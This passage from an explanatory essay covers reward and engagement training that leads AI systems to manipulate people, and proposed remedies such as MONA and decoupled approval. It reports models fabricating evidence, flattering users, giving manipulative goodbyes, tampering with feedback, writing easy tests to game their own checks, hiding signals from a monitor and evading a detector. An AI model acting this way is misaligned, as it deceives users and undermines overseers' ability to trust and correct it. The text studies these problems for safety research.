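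Misrepresenting the evidence, telling the juror what to believe and giving false information had some of the strongest positive associations. But several honest strategies also had positive associations, including logical argument and anchoring, which means leading with information that becomes the reference point for what follows. The reward depends only on the juror's belief, so the model gets the same reward for the same rise in belief whether it reasons or invents a witness. Training can therefore favour whichever method the model finds most easily. These are only correlations, and a single speech can combine several strategies, so they don't measure how much each strategy persuades.

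The division into honest and dishonest strategies is open to dispute. Wei and colleagues classed 31 of the 42 strategies as acceptable, including appeals to guilt and fear. The Google DeepMind study described earlier counted such appeals as manipulative cues, so by its standard the models may have manipulated the juror more than these figures suggest.

The researchers also tested whether the models could recognise their own fabrications. They gave a model the evidence and one of its fabricated claims and asked whether the claim was true, either as a plain question or during the trial. Claims invented later in training were easier to recognise as false, but the trained models had become worse at recognising them, and did worst when asked during the trial. Some fabrications were therefore probably errors rather than deliberate lies. The reward encourages both, so a model can become more misleading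 without intending to deceive.

### Keeping a persuasive model honest

Wei and colleagues then tried several ways to keep the gain in persuasion without the dishonesty. The simplest was to define the permitted and forbidden strategies in the prompt. Before any training for persuasion, this reduced the number of forbidden strategies per trial by 6% for the smaller model and 14% for the larger one. When the models also learned from honest speeches written by GPT-5.4-mini, the reductions were 45% and 16%. But once training rewarded belief change alone, the models quickly returned to forbidden strategies, though those that had learned from the honest speeches still used fewer. Sometimes a model used a strategy in its speech even though its written reasoning had identified that strategy as forbidden.

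Teaching the models to detect fabrications didn't solve the problem either. They became almost perfect at detecting them but used about as many forbidden strategies as before. Yudkowsky made a similar point in the dispute over smiley faces, when he distinguished what a machine can recognise from what it is rewarded for.

Penalizing forbidden strategies worked better. The researchers subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each kind used in a trial, so using one increased the reward only if it raised the juror's belief by more than 30 percentage points. After 200 steps, the penalty had reduced the number of forbidden strategies by 57% for the smaller model and 55% for the larger one. Starting with the honest speeches increased the reductions to 72% and 61%.

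The models also gained less persuasiveness with the penalty. Belief change improved by about 76% and 132% in the original runs, which had no safeguards. It improved by 27% and 26% with the penalty alone, and by 31% and 49% with both the penalty and the honest speeches. Part of the original gain may have depended on dishonesty, or the penalised models may not have found the best honest arguments.

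False statements fell less than coercive language did. One possible reason is that the penalty was the same for one fabricated claim as for six, so fabricating more claims after the first added no penalty. The same model played the juror, applied the penalty and counted the remaining violations, so the prosecutor could have learned to commit violations that the model didn't detect. But human reviewers agreed with 95% of the model's verdicts on 30 trials, some of them from models trained with the penalty, so undetected violations are less likely to explain the whole improvement.

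### Small models and simulated judges

The models in these experiments are all much smaller than today's best models. A stronger model might have safety training that is harder to undo, or it might find ways to influence people sooner. Wei and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a 14-billion-parameter model, which is still small. They also cite a test by Andon Labs in which Claude Opus 5, a leading model in 2026, used dishonest tactics when negotiating with suppliers. This test shows that size doesn't prevent such behaviour, but it doesn't show that training for persuasion caused it.

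A more serious objection is that the researchers decided what the simulated judges would reward. The therapy users approved of encouragement because their instructions told them to. Those results show what training does when such users exist, but not how common they are. The 2% experiment partly answers this objection by showing that a small minority can be enough.

Wen and colleagues (2024), cited by Williams and colleagues, found that training on feedback from human judges can teach models to convince people that wrong answers are right. The questions were about facts and computer code, so the stakes were lower than in therapy. Real users can also find out the truth later, for example when they arrive at a hotel that has no reservation for them, but their rating will reflect this only if they can still change it.

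Another limitation is that models did most of the grading. In El and Zou's human check, GPT-4o gave the right answer for 18 of 20 messages on each of four harms, and for 16 of 20 on encouragement of unsafe behaviour. But GPT-4o had judged only about half of each 20 to be harmless. Ten such messages are too few to show whether it misses one harmful message in a hundred or one in a thousand, and that difference matters a great deal when the measured rate is about 1%. This is a strong reason to doubt a rise from 0.91% to 1.27%, but a much weaker reason to doubt a rise from one fabricated claim per trial to six.

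A low average rate of harmful replies can hide frequent harm to a small group of users. If a model gives harmful advice only to the 2% of users it has learned to target, its average will be low even if those users receive such advice every time. Developers would need to compare groups of users as well as count harmful replies.

### Flattery in ChatGPT

Deployed systems have real users and larger models, but the causes of their behaviour are harder to identify. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it a few days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

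The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable replies and "likely" amplified the problem. But the update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI doesn't describe a version trained without the ratings. The ratings are therefore a plausible contributing cause. The simulated experiments make this more plausible, but nobody has isolated the ratings' effect.

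OpenAI's checks before release also relied partly on user approval. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of users' positive signals, and later called this the wrong decision. User approval is a poor check on a model that has learned to seek it, because flattery can improve the model's results in both training and the trial.

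OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That could discourage flattery that people soon tire of. But as with recommenders, a longer horizon can also reward a system for making its users dependent on it.

### Chatbots selected for longer conversations

Chai, an app on which people talk to artificial friends and fictional characters, used engagement more directly. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, trained a reward model on the app's conversations. One version predicted whether the user would keep writing after a reply. Another predicted whether the user would accept the reply or press a button for a new one, and a third combined the two. The chatbot wrote four possible replies each time,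 and the app sent the one with the highest score, but the chatbot was not trained on these scores.

The researchers assigned new users to the different versions and followed them for 30 days. The table shows the changes compared with a chatbot that used no reward model. Retention is the share of users who were still using the app on day 30.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention |
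|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Selecting replies by predicted engagement made people talk for longer and return more often. But of the three versions, the one that lengthened conversations most improved retention least. Some of what kept people talking evidently didn't make them return, so a company that chose a version by conversation length alone would have retained the fewest users.

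Irvine and colleagues assume that people talk longer to a chatbot they find captivating. They report how long people talked, but not how the replies changed. The selected replies may have been more entertaining, or they may have ended more often with a question or an unfinished story. The experiment therefore shows that selecting replies increased engagement, but not whether it did so through better conversation or manipulation.

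### Replies to a goodbye

A chatbot whose success depends on engagement benefits when a user who is about to leave stays instead. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six companion apps by having a language model chat briefly with each one and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply used emotional manipulation, such as complaining that the user was leaving too soon, pleading loneliness or hinting at something the user would miss.

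| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The first five apps averaged 37.4%. Flourish, which produced no such replies, is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose.

To test whether these replies work, the researchers had 1,161 people talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with either an ordinary farewell or one of five manipulative replies. All five kept people talking for longer, and the most effective was "before you go, I want to say one more thing". People who received it sent another 3.6 messages on average and stayed for another 98 seconds, compared with 0.2 messages and 16 seconds after an ordinary farewell. Part of this difference is unsurprising, because people had to reply to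 hear the one more thing.

A second experiment with 1,160 people compared that reply with an ordinary farewell. The reply made people more curious, but they didn't expect to enjoy continuing any more than people who received the farewell did. In the first experiment, De Freitas and colleagues also read a sample of conversations where people kept writing after a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving. A measure that counts messages would record these responses, such as "You can't stop me", as engagement.

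The most effective reply also seemed least likely to drive users away. In another experiment, people read one of the replies and said how likely they would be to stop using the app. Pleading and physical threats, such as pretending to grab the user's arm, made them much more likely to say they would leave, but the promise of one more thing did not. If a company trained a chatbot to prolong conversations and also penalised it for losing users, the penalty might remove the pleading but leave the more effective promise of one more thing.

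These experiments show that an engagement target would reward manipulative goodbyes, but not that such a target produced the ones in the apps. The companies could have instructed the models to write them, or the models could have copied them from fiction and romantic role-play, where characters often beg each other to stay. Chai's app had the lowest rate of the five, which is a reason for caution because the company had published its method of selecting replies for engagement. But its system may have changed since 2023, and the apps differ in many other ways. A company could identify the cause by rewarding only one of two otherwise identical chatbots for keeping people talking, as in the comparison described for recommenders.

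## Changing the target so that influence does not pay

Deleting laughter from a transcript and penalising dishonest arguments dealt with tricks that somebody had already noticed. A developer can also try to ensure that a system gains nothing from influencing people, even through tricks nobody has thought of. Most proposals change whose response counts or which effects of the system's choices count, while simpler ones limit the task.

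### Scoring future shows by present taste

With a laugh count, the same people experience a show and judge it. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard separates these roles, so that people at one time can judge events at another. His agent first learns a model of the world that includes a model of each person. To evaluate a possible future, it gives each person's present-day model an interactive tour of that future and gets a rating between 0 and 1. It then averages the ratings. Changing people's future tastes can't raise the average, because the ratings come only from models of people as they are today.

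In the catchphrase example, today's audience would give every catchphrase show 2 laughs, even one performed years from now. Over H shows, the catchphrase gets 2H laughs and written jokes get 6H, so drilling the catchphrase is never the better strategy.

Hibbard also fixes the list of people whose ratings count. Otherwise the agent could gain by creating people who are easy to please. Anyone who dies counts as zero, so the agent can't raise the average by letting unhappy people die. A theatre that followed the same rule would keep counting the people who walked out and ignore any fans the system brought in to replace them.

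The design requires a detailed model of every person, which Hibbard admits is very intrusive. It also relies on people judging a future they have only visited in a simulation. His equations are far too large to compute exactly, so any real system would have to approximate them.

Present taste also goes out of date. Hibbard thinks it would be a catastrophe if AI systems kept serving our old values, and asks whether we would want the prejudices of past centuries to govern the world today. He therefore defines the agent so that it periodically relearns people's values. But he warns that an agent maximising its current values might act to remove these updates, because they would change what it pursues. To avoid this conflict, he proposes another design in which the agent also models itself.

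### Other choices of judge

Present taste is only one possible target. The catchphrase example uses a model of a changing judge from Carroll and colleagues, who compare eight objectives, including the real-time one that counts laughs as they happen. The table covers six of these objectives for ten shows, assuming that the audience's taste would stay the same without the system.

| Whose taste scores the shows | Catchphrase | Written jokes |
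|---|---|---|
| The audience's at each show (real-time) | 76 | 60 |
| The audience's at the start (initial) | 20 | 60 |
| The audience's at the end (final) | 90 | 60 |
| What the audience's would have been without the system (natural change) | 20 | 60 |
| The audience's at each show, with influence forbidden (constrained) | Ruled out | 60 |
| One the developer chooses (privileged) | 20 or 90 | 60 |

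The *initial* objective is Hibbard's rule without the updates. Its main fault is what Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in, in which the system holds people to whatever they wanted when it learned their preferences. Suppose the audience already loves the catchphrase when the system arrives. The system will score every catchphrase show at 9 and keep performing such shows even after the audience has tired of the joke. Relearning the audience's taste may not help, because people whose taste the system has kept in place may ask for more of the same.

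The initial objective can also reward changing people. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one wouldn't make him happy. An AI assistant judged by that ambition does best by pushing him into poetry and keeping him there, even though he then hates his life, because the objective doesn't count his later opinion.

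The *final* objective has people judge everything in retrospect, on the theory that they grow wiser. It favors drilling more than counting laughs does. Once the audience has learned the catchphrase, it approves even of the two dull shows that taught it, so the catchphrase scores 9H against 6H. Drilling becomes the better choice from the second show instead of the fifth. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training language models on human preferences resembles this objective, since raters judge a reply after it has affected them. That would help explain why such training can produce flattery.

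The *natural-change* objective scores each show by the taste the audience would have had if the system had done nothing. It allows for taste that changes on its own, so it avoids some of the lock-in. But it depends on a forecast. If the audience would have picked up the catchphrase anyway with probability p, perhaps from television, a catchphrase show would be worth 2 + 7p laughs on average, which exceeds 6 once p is above 4/7. The objective also does not reward improving people's taste beyond what would have happened anyway.

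The *constrained* objective counts laughs as they happen but forbids any strategy that alters how the audience's taste develops. It rules out drilling completely, but it would also rule out written jokes if they changed anyone's taste at all. In most of the paper's examples, the only strategy it recommends is to do nothing.

With the *privileged* objective, the developer decides which taste is right, such as the taste people would have if they were better informed. The table shows that this choice can reverse the result, since people reject the catchphrase under their original taste but prefer it under their trained taste.

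### A veto for every version of the judge

Carroll and colleagues propose an objective that avoids choosing between versions of the judge. A strategy qualifies only if every version the system could bring about likes the results at least as much as the results of doing nothing. The system must then pick a qualifying strategy that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another.

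The outcome depends on what doing nothing means. If it means performing the usual written jokes, the original audience vetoes the catchphrase, because it values the catchphrase at 2H and the jokes at 6H. If it means silence, the rule permits drilling. Both versions of the audience prefer the catchphrase to silence, and the trained version also prefers it to the written jokes, so the jokes aren't better for both. For the veto to protect an audience, the developer has to compare the system with a decent alternative, such as an ordinary comedian.

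The veto can also be too strong. It would stop a recommender from turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, but it would also stop the personal trainer from nudging Diana, because Diana objects when she is tired. When no action passes the veto, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking whether anyone should build the system.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either rewards some influence that people would object to or is too cautious to be practical. Better measurement wouldn't solve this, because they already assume that the developer knows how every version of the judge would respond. As the cases of Bob and Diana showed, we can't tell from the scores alone which influence is acceptable. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage, without a theory, to help friends whose wishes change.

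### Scoring one show at a time

The eighth objective is *myopic*, meaning it rewards the system only for the current show. The original audience laughs 2 times at a catchphrase show and 6 times at written jokes, so the system writes jokes and never starts drilling the catchphrase.

The system will still plant a laugher in the audience if that raises tonight's count from 6 laughs to 7. It will also switch to the catchphrase if the audience learns it elsewhere, because a show with the catchphrase would then get 9 laughs. The developers have to be short-sighted too, because choosing between versions of the system by a whole season's laughs would act as an outer loop with a longer horizon.

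### Leaving out the laughs that come through taste

A more selective fix keeps the long horizon but doesn't count reward gained through one particular route. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* is about parts of the world it calls *delicate*, which are hard to specify a right state for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. Its example is people's political beliefs, and an audience's taste also fits the definition.

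For a comedy system, the method has three steps:

1. Predict how the audience's taste would develop under some default programme.
2. For each show the system could perform, predict how many laughs that show and later ones would get from an audience with the default taste.
3. Choose the show with the highest total.

A show can still raise the total by being funny, but not by changing the audience's taste, because the calculation holds that taste to its default course. The default can come from simulating a trusted strategy, a rule about how taste usually develops, or assuming taste stays as it is now. The natural-change objective is closely related, and Carroll and colleagues list this paper as an example of it.

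In the simplest test, an agent could take a long or a short path to an ice-cream cone. The cone was worth 10 points by the short path, but only 1 by the long path because it melted on the way. A person was blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushed the person into a river and took the short path. The path-specific agent calculated its reward as if the person would stay put whatever the agent did, so pushing added nothing to that reward and the agent took the long path.

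The researchers then made the agent act at random 10% of the time. Sometimes it pushed the person into the river by accident, and then it took the short path. It had no incentive to cause the change, but it exploited the change once it happened. A comedy system trained this way wouldn't teach an audience a catchphrase, but it would use one that the audience already knew.

The second test was the simulated recommender experiment mentioned earlier. Removing the incentive reduced the drift in users' preferences but did not eliminate it, and even random recommendations changed preferences somewhat. All three kinds of default reduced the drift, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time.

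Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if the delicate thing is also *stable*, meaning that a system that isn't trying to change it is unlikely to do harm. The paper compares such a thing to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. Taste in comedy may be less stable. If the jokes that people find funniest today also coarsen their taste, a system designed only to tell funny jokes will coarsen it.

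The calculation also depends on how an audience with a different history would have responded to a show, which nobody can observe. According to the paper, experiments alone can't determine this response beyond a single step, so a developer needs a simulation or further assumptions.

### Asking about a joke the system did not tell

A system can also gain by corrupting the feedback itself. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes separating the action a system performs from the action a supervisor rates. At each step, the system draws two actions independently from the same strategy, performs one, and is trained only on the supervisor's rating of the other.

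Suppose a supervisor would rate a joke at 6 and a stunt with planted laughers at 4, but the laughers put the supervisor in a good mood, which adds 5 points to any rating given that night. If the supervisor rates the act the system performs, the joke gets 6 and the stunt gets 9, so the system learns to perform the stunt. If the supervisor instead rates a separately chosen act, and the system performs the stunt on half the nights, the good mood adds an average of 2.5 points to the ratings of both acts. The joke then gets 8.5 and the stunt 6.5, so the system learns to perform the joke.

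Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated room where a system collected apples. The distance between two blocks recorded its feedback, so it could change the feedback by moving the blocks. The table shows how often it changed the feedback this way and how much reward it earned from apples.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
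| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action performed | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback the system could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The last system had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate was presumably accidental, and decoupled approval did no worse. Most of the improvement, though, came from a design that both approval methods shared, in which the supervisor considered the long-term value of each action and the system looked only one step ahead. This alone reduced tampering from 78% to 18%, without decoupling. With a different learning algorithm, the rates were 26% for ordinary approval and 12% for decoupled approval.

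The penalty failed because the penalised system learned during training to shift each block a little at a time, which the detector often missed. The detector had caught all the tampering by a separate system that hadn't trained against it. A system penalised for dishonest arguments could likewise learn to make ones that go undetected.

These results come from two training runs per method, and the supervisor was a neural network that had learned the task with secure feedback. A human supervisor might find it hard to rate an action that nobody performs. Jokes should be easier to rate this way, because the supervisor can read the script.

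The theory also assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every rating. A warm-up act comes close to this, since a good mood helps most jokes, but drilling a catchphrase does not. It raises the audience's rating of the catchphrase from 2 to 9 and leaves written jokes at 6, so once the audience has learned the catchphrase, it rates higher than the jokes whichever act the system performs. Uesato and colleagues call actions that raise their own ratings "self-aggrandizing" and acknowledge that their proof does not cover them.

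### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted supervisor

A system that looks only one show ahead can't plan a good series. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) try to restore some foresight without restoring the incentive to manipulate later judges. Their method, *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), rewards each action for its immediate result and for a supervisor's estimate of how much it will help later. The supervisor must make that estimate without seeing what follows.

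In a comedy version, a producer reads the plan for each show and awards points for its value to the rest of the run. A drilling show gets 2 laughs and a show of written jokes gets 6, so the system will drill only if the producer gives the drilling show over 4 points more than the written one. The system benefits from the 9-laugh shows that come later only if the producer foresees them and approves.

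Farquhar and colleagues compared this method with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks:

- **Writing code.** A language model wrote test cases and then wrote a program, which it had to get through its own tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests. Its reward rose while its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better programs.
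- **Reviewing loans.** A model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten version. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary, which the monitor didn't catch. With MONA it did not.
- **Pushing boxes.** A simple agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it saw this happen. Agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera and push in a second box. The MONA agent pushed in one.

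The code-writing task most resembles a creative system that shapes its own judge, because the model's first step determined how the training program would score its second. MONA removed the reward for making a good score easier to get in the second step, and the researchers didn't have to recognise an easy test for this to work. But none of the tasks had a human audience, and the two with language models lasted only two steps.

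The protection disappeared when approval depended on results. In a variation of the loan task, the researchers rated each summary by how well a fixed copy of the model made the decision using it. The model again learned to signal nationality through tone. A comedy producer who waits to see how later audiences laugh would bring back drilling in the same way.

Accurate forecasts can cause this problem too. Farquhar and colleagues warn that if a supervisor relied on a prediction market, traders might notice the hidden signal, correctly predict a high reward, and so cause the supervisor to approve it. A producer who only predicts total laughs would also approve the catchphrase for a ten-show run, because it really does get more laughs. The producer has to judge whether the plan is good, so the effect-based target partly becomes a target based on somebody's opinion of the work.

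MONA doesn't prevent manipulation that takes only one step. The system can still flatter a user or plant someone in the audience to laugh, and it has an incentive to oversell its plans to the producer. MONA also sacrifices good plans that the supervisor can't understand. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that a system trained with it could have found AlphaGo's move 37, and a producer with conventional taste might never approve a running joke that takes five shows to get its laugh.

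Supervisors' time is expensive, so a developer would probably train a model to predict their approval. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried this on the box-pushing task. With perfect approval, the agent did what its designers intended 99.9% of the time. With the best learned approval, it never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes the low rate to too little learning, since the run lasted only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that rarely completes the task hasn't had much chance to cheat, so we still don't know whether learned approval is safe.

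### Limiting the task

Smaller tasks offer fewer opportunities for influence. A system asked for one joke of under a hundred words has no later show at which it could benefit from having trained its audience. If it can only return text, it can't hire people to laugh or choose who buys tickets. These limits are easy to impose and don't require a theory of taste, but they don't prevent manipulation that fits within the hundred words, such as adding "Haha!" or a plea for five stars.

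A limit on effort can even make things worse. If a better punchline takes a minute to find and a cue takes a second to add, a system with ten seconds will add the cue.

Another way to limit a task is to ask for enough laughs instead of as many as possible. Suppose the target is an average of at least 5 laughs a show, with no credit for more. Written jokes meet it from the first show. Drilling falls short over three shows, with 13 laughs when 15 are required, but succeeds over four, with 22 when 20 are required. From then on, both strategies satisfy the target equally. The target no longer has an influence incentive, because one of the best strategies leaves the audience alone, but it doesn't discourage drilling either. A system would probably settle on written jokes, which reach the threshold sooner.

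Requiring 5 laughs in every show would exclude drilling, because drilling gets only 2 laughs in each of the first two shows. But an ambitious developer could set the target so high that the system has no honest way to meet it. Written jokes can never average 7 laughs, whereas drilling does over seven or more shows.

Chance weakens the guarantee as well. In the theatre example, the old jokes average 40 laughs, and the extras (fans, a warm-up and recorded laughter) raise the average to 50. If laughs occur independently, the jokes alone will miss a target of 35 laughs about one night in five, while the jokes with the extras will miss it about one night in a hundred. A system that maximises its chance of reaching the target will therefore still use the extras. A developer can reduce this incentive by setting the target well below what good jokes usually achieve, but weaker jokes will then meet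 it too.

### New listeners and later ratings

The natural-change and path-specific rules both depend on how people would respond if the system had never influenced them. A developer can measure this instead of simulating it, by having the system perform for its regular audience but taking the score from a panel that has never encountered its work. The panel gives every catchphrase show 2 laughs, so over H shows drilling the catchphrase scores 2H, while written jokes score 6H.

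Uesato and colleagues describe a similar precaution that Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed for question-answering systems. In this scheme, training never uses feedback on an answer that a human supervisor has seen. Context swapping, which moves learners between copies of an environment, is also meant to stop a learner from benefiting from the changes it makes.

Each panel member is useful for only one show, or a few at most, so panels are expensive for a system that trains on millions of drafts. An audience model that starts afresh every time is cheaper but has the weaknesses already described. Cues within a show can still influence a panel, so the developer has to remove them separately. If a system writes for most of the population, there may also be no fresh listeners left.

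The developer has to decide how much counts as the work, as with the joke about the lost umbrella. A panel that hears only one show will miss jokes that depend on earlier shows, but hearing a whole series may train the panel.

Asking people later deals with a different problem, which is that first reactions can be short-lived or mistaken. A good mood wears off overnight, and a user who praised a booking assistant will change their mind on learning that the hotel has no reservation for them. Farquhar and colleagues describe a proposal by Liang and colleagues (2025) to reduce flattery by showing raters a simulation of the results of an AI system's advice before they rate it. Farquhar and colleagues object that rating outcomes gives the system an incentive to manipulate later steps, as the variation of the loan task showed.

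The objection is decisive for taste, because a delayed rating from the same audience is close to the final objective, under which the catchphrase earns 9H. Delaying the rating works well when raters come to notice the trick, but badly when the trick has lastingly changed the raters themselves. A developer worried about both kinds of trick could ask the regular audience later whether it regrets anything, and ask new listeners whether the jokes are funny.

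### Asking people how they want their tastes to change

Most of these rules treat all changes in taste alike, even though people welcome some of them. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, make this criticism of path-specific objectives and of the recommender that Carroll, Dragan and colleagues penalised for shifting its users' tastes. One of the two writers, for example, dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, and would benefit from a recommender that brought about this change.

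Ashton and Franklin call a preference about one's own preferences a *meta-preference*. Someone with a guilty pleasure, for example, enjoys a film but wishes they didn't. People also care how their preferences change, and generally prefer learning something for themselves to being manipulated into it. They suggest that a recommender that can predict how an item will change a user should ask permission before showing it, and compare this to film ratings, which warn people about content before they watch.

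The scores lack information about which changes people would agree to in advance. Diana may say beforehand that she wants to become someone who exercises, while Bob would refuse to become a conspiracy theorist. Similarly, an audience could agree to learn a difficult style of comedy but decline to be taught a catchphrase by repetition.

The proposal comes without an experiment, and one reason to doubt it is that people may not know their own preferences well. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* describes experiments in which men chose between photographs of two women, and researchers sometimes secretly handed them the one they had rejected. Many of the men then explained why they had preferred that photograph. Ashton and Franklin also accept that a recommender might change meta-preferences, although these are more stable than ordinary preferences, and then change the user's tastes with apparent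 permission. Because a system that gets more reward when people say yes will learn to ask persuasively, someone else should write the question.

### Works that teach their audience

Freezing taste does the most harm to works that people have to learn to enjoy. A new idiom that a composer teaches listeners to enjoy can get the same scores as the catchphrase. If it does, then judged by the listeners' original taste, it scores 20 over ten concerts, while familiar music scores 60. A panel of new listeners gives the same totals. The constrained objective rules out the new idiom altogether. A system trained under any of these rules would learn to write familiar music.

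Some of the other repairs leave room for teaching. Listeners can agree in advance to be taught. Under MONA, the supervisor can award the early concerts enough points to make up for their low scores, so the system may change people's taste if someone has understood and endorsed the plan. In both cases a person decides that the lesson is worth having, rather than the system discovering by trial and error that teaching raises its score.

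A developer could also replace the panel of listeners who know nothing of the idiom with people who learned it from other composers and have never heard this system's music. These listeners have the practice that Hume wanted in a judge, and they did not get it from the system. If they enjoy the new piece, the system gets credit for writing well in the idiom. No such panel exists for the catchphrase, because only the system's own repetition makes it funny. Nor would one exist for the first composer to write in an idiom, because the only practised listeners would be those the composer had taught.
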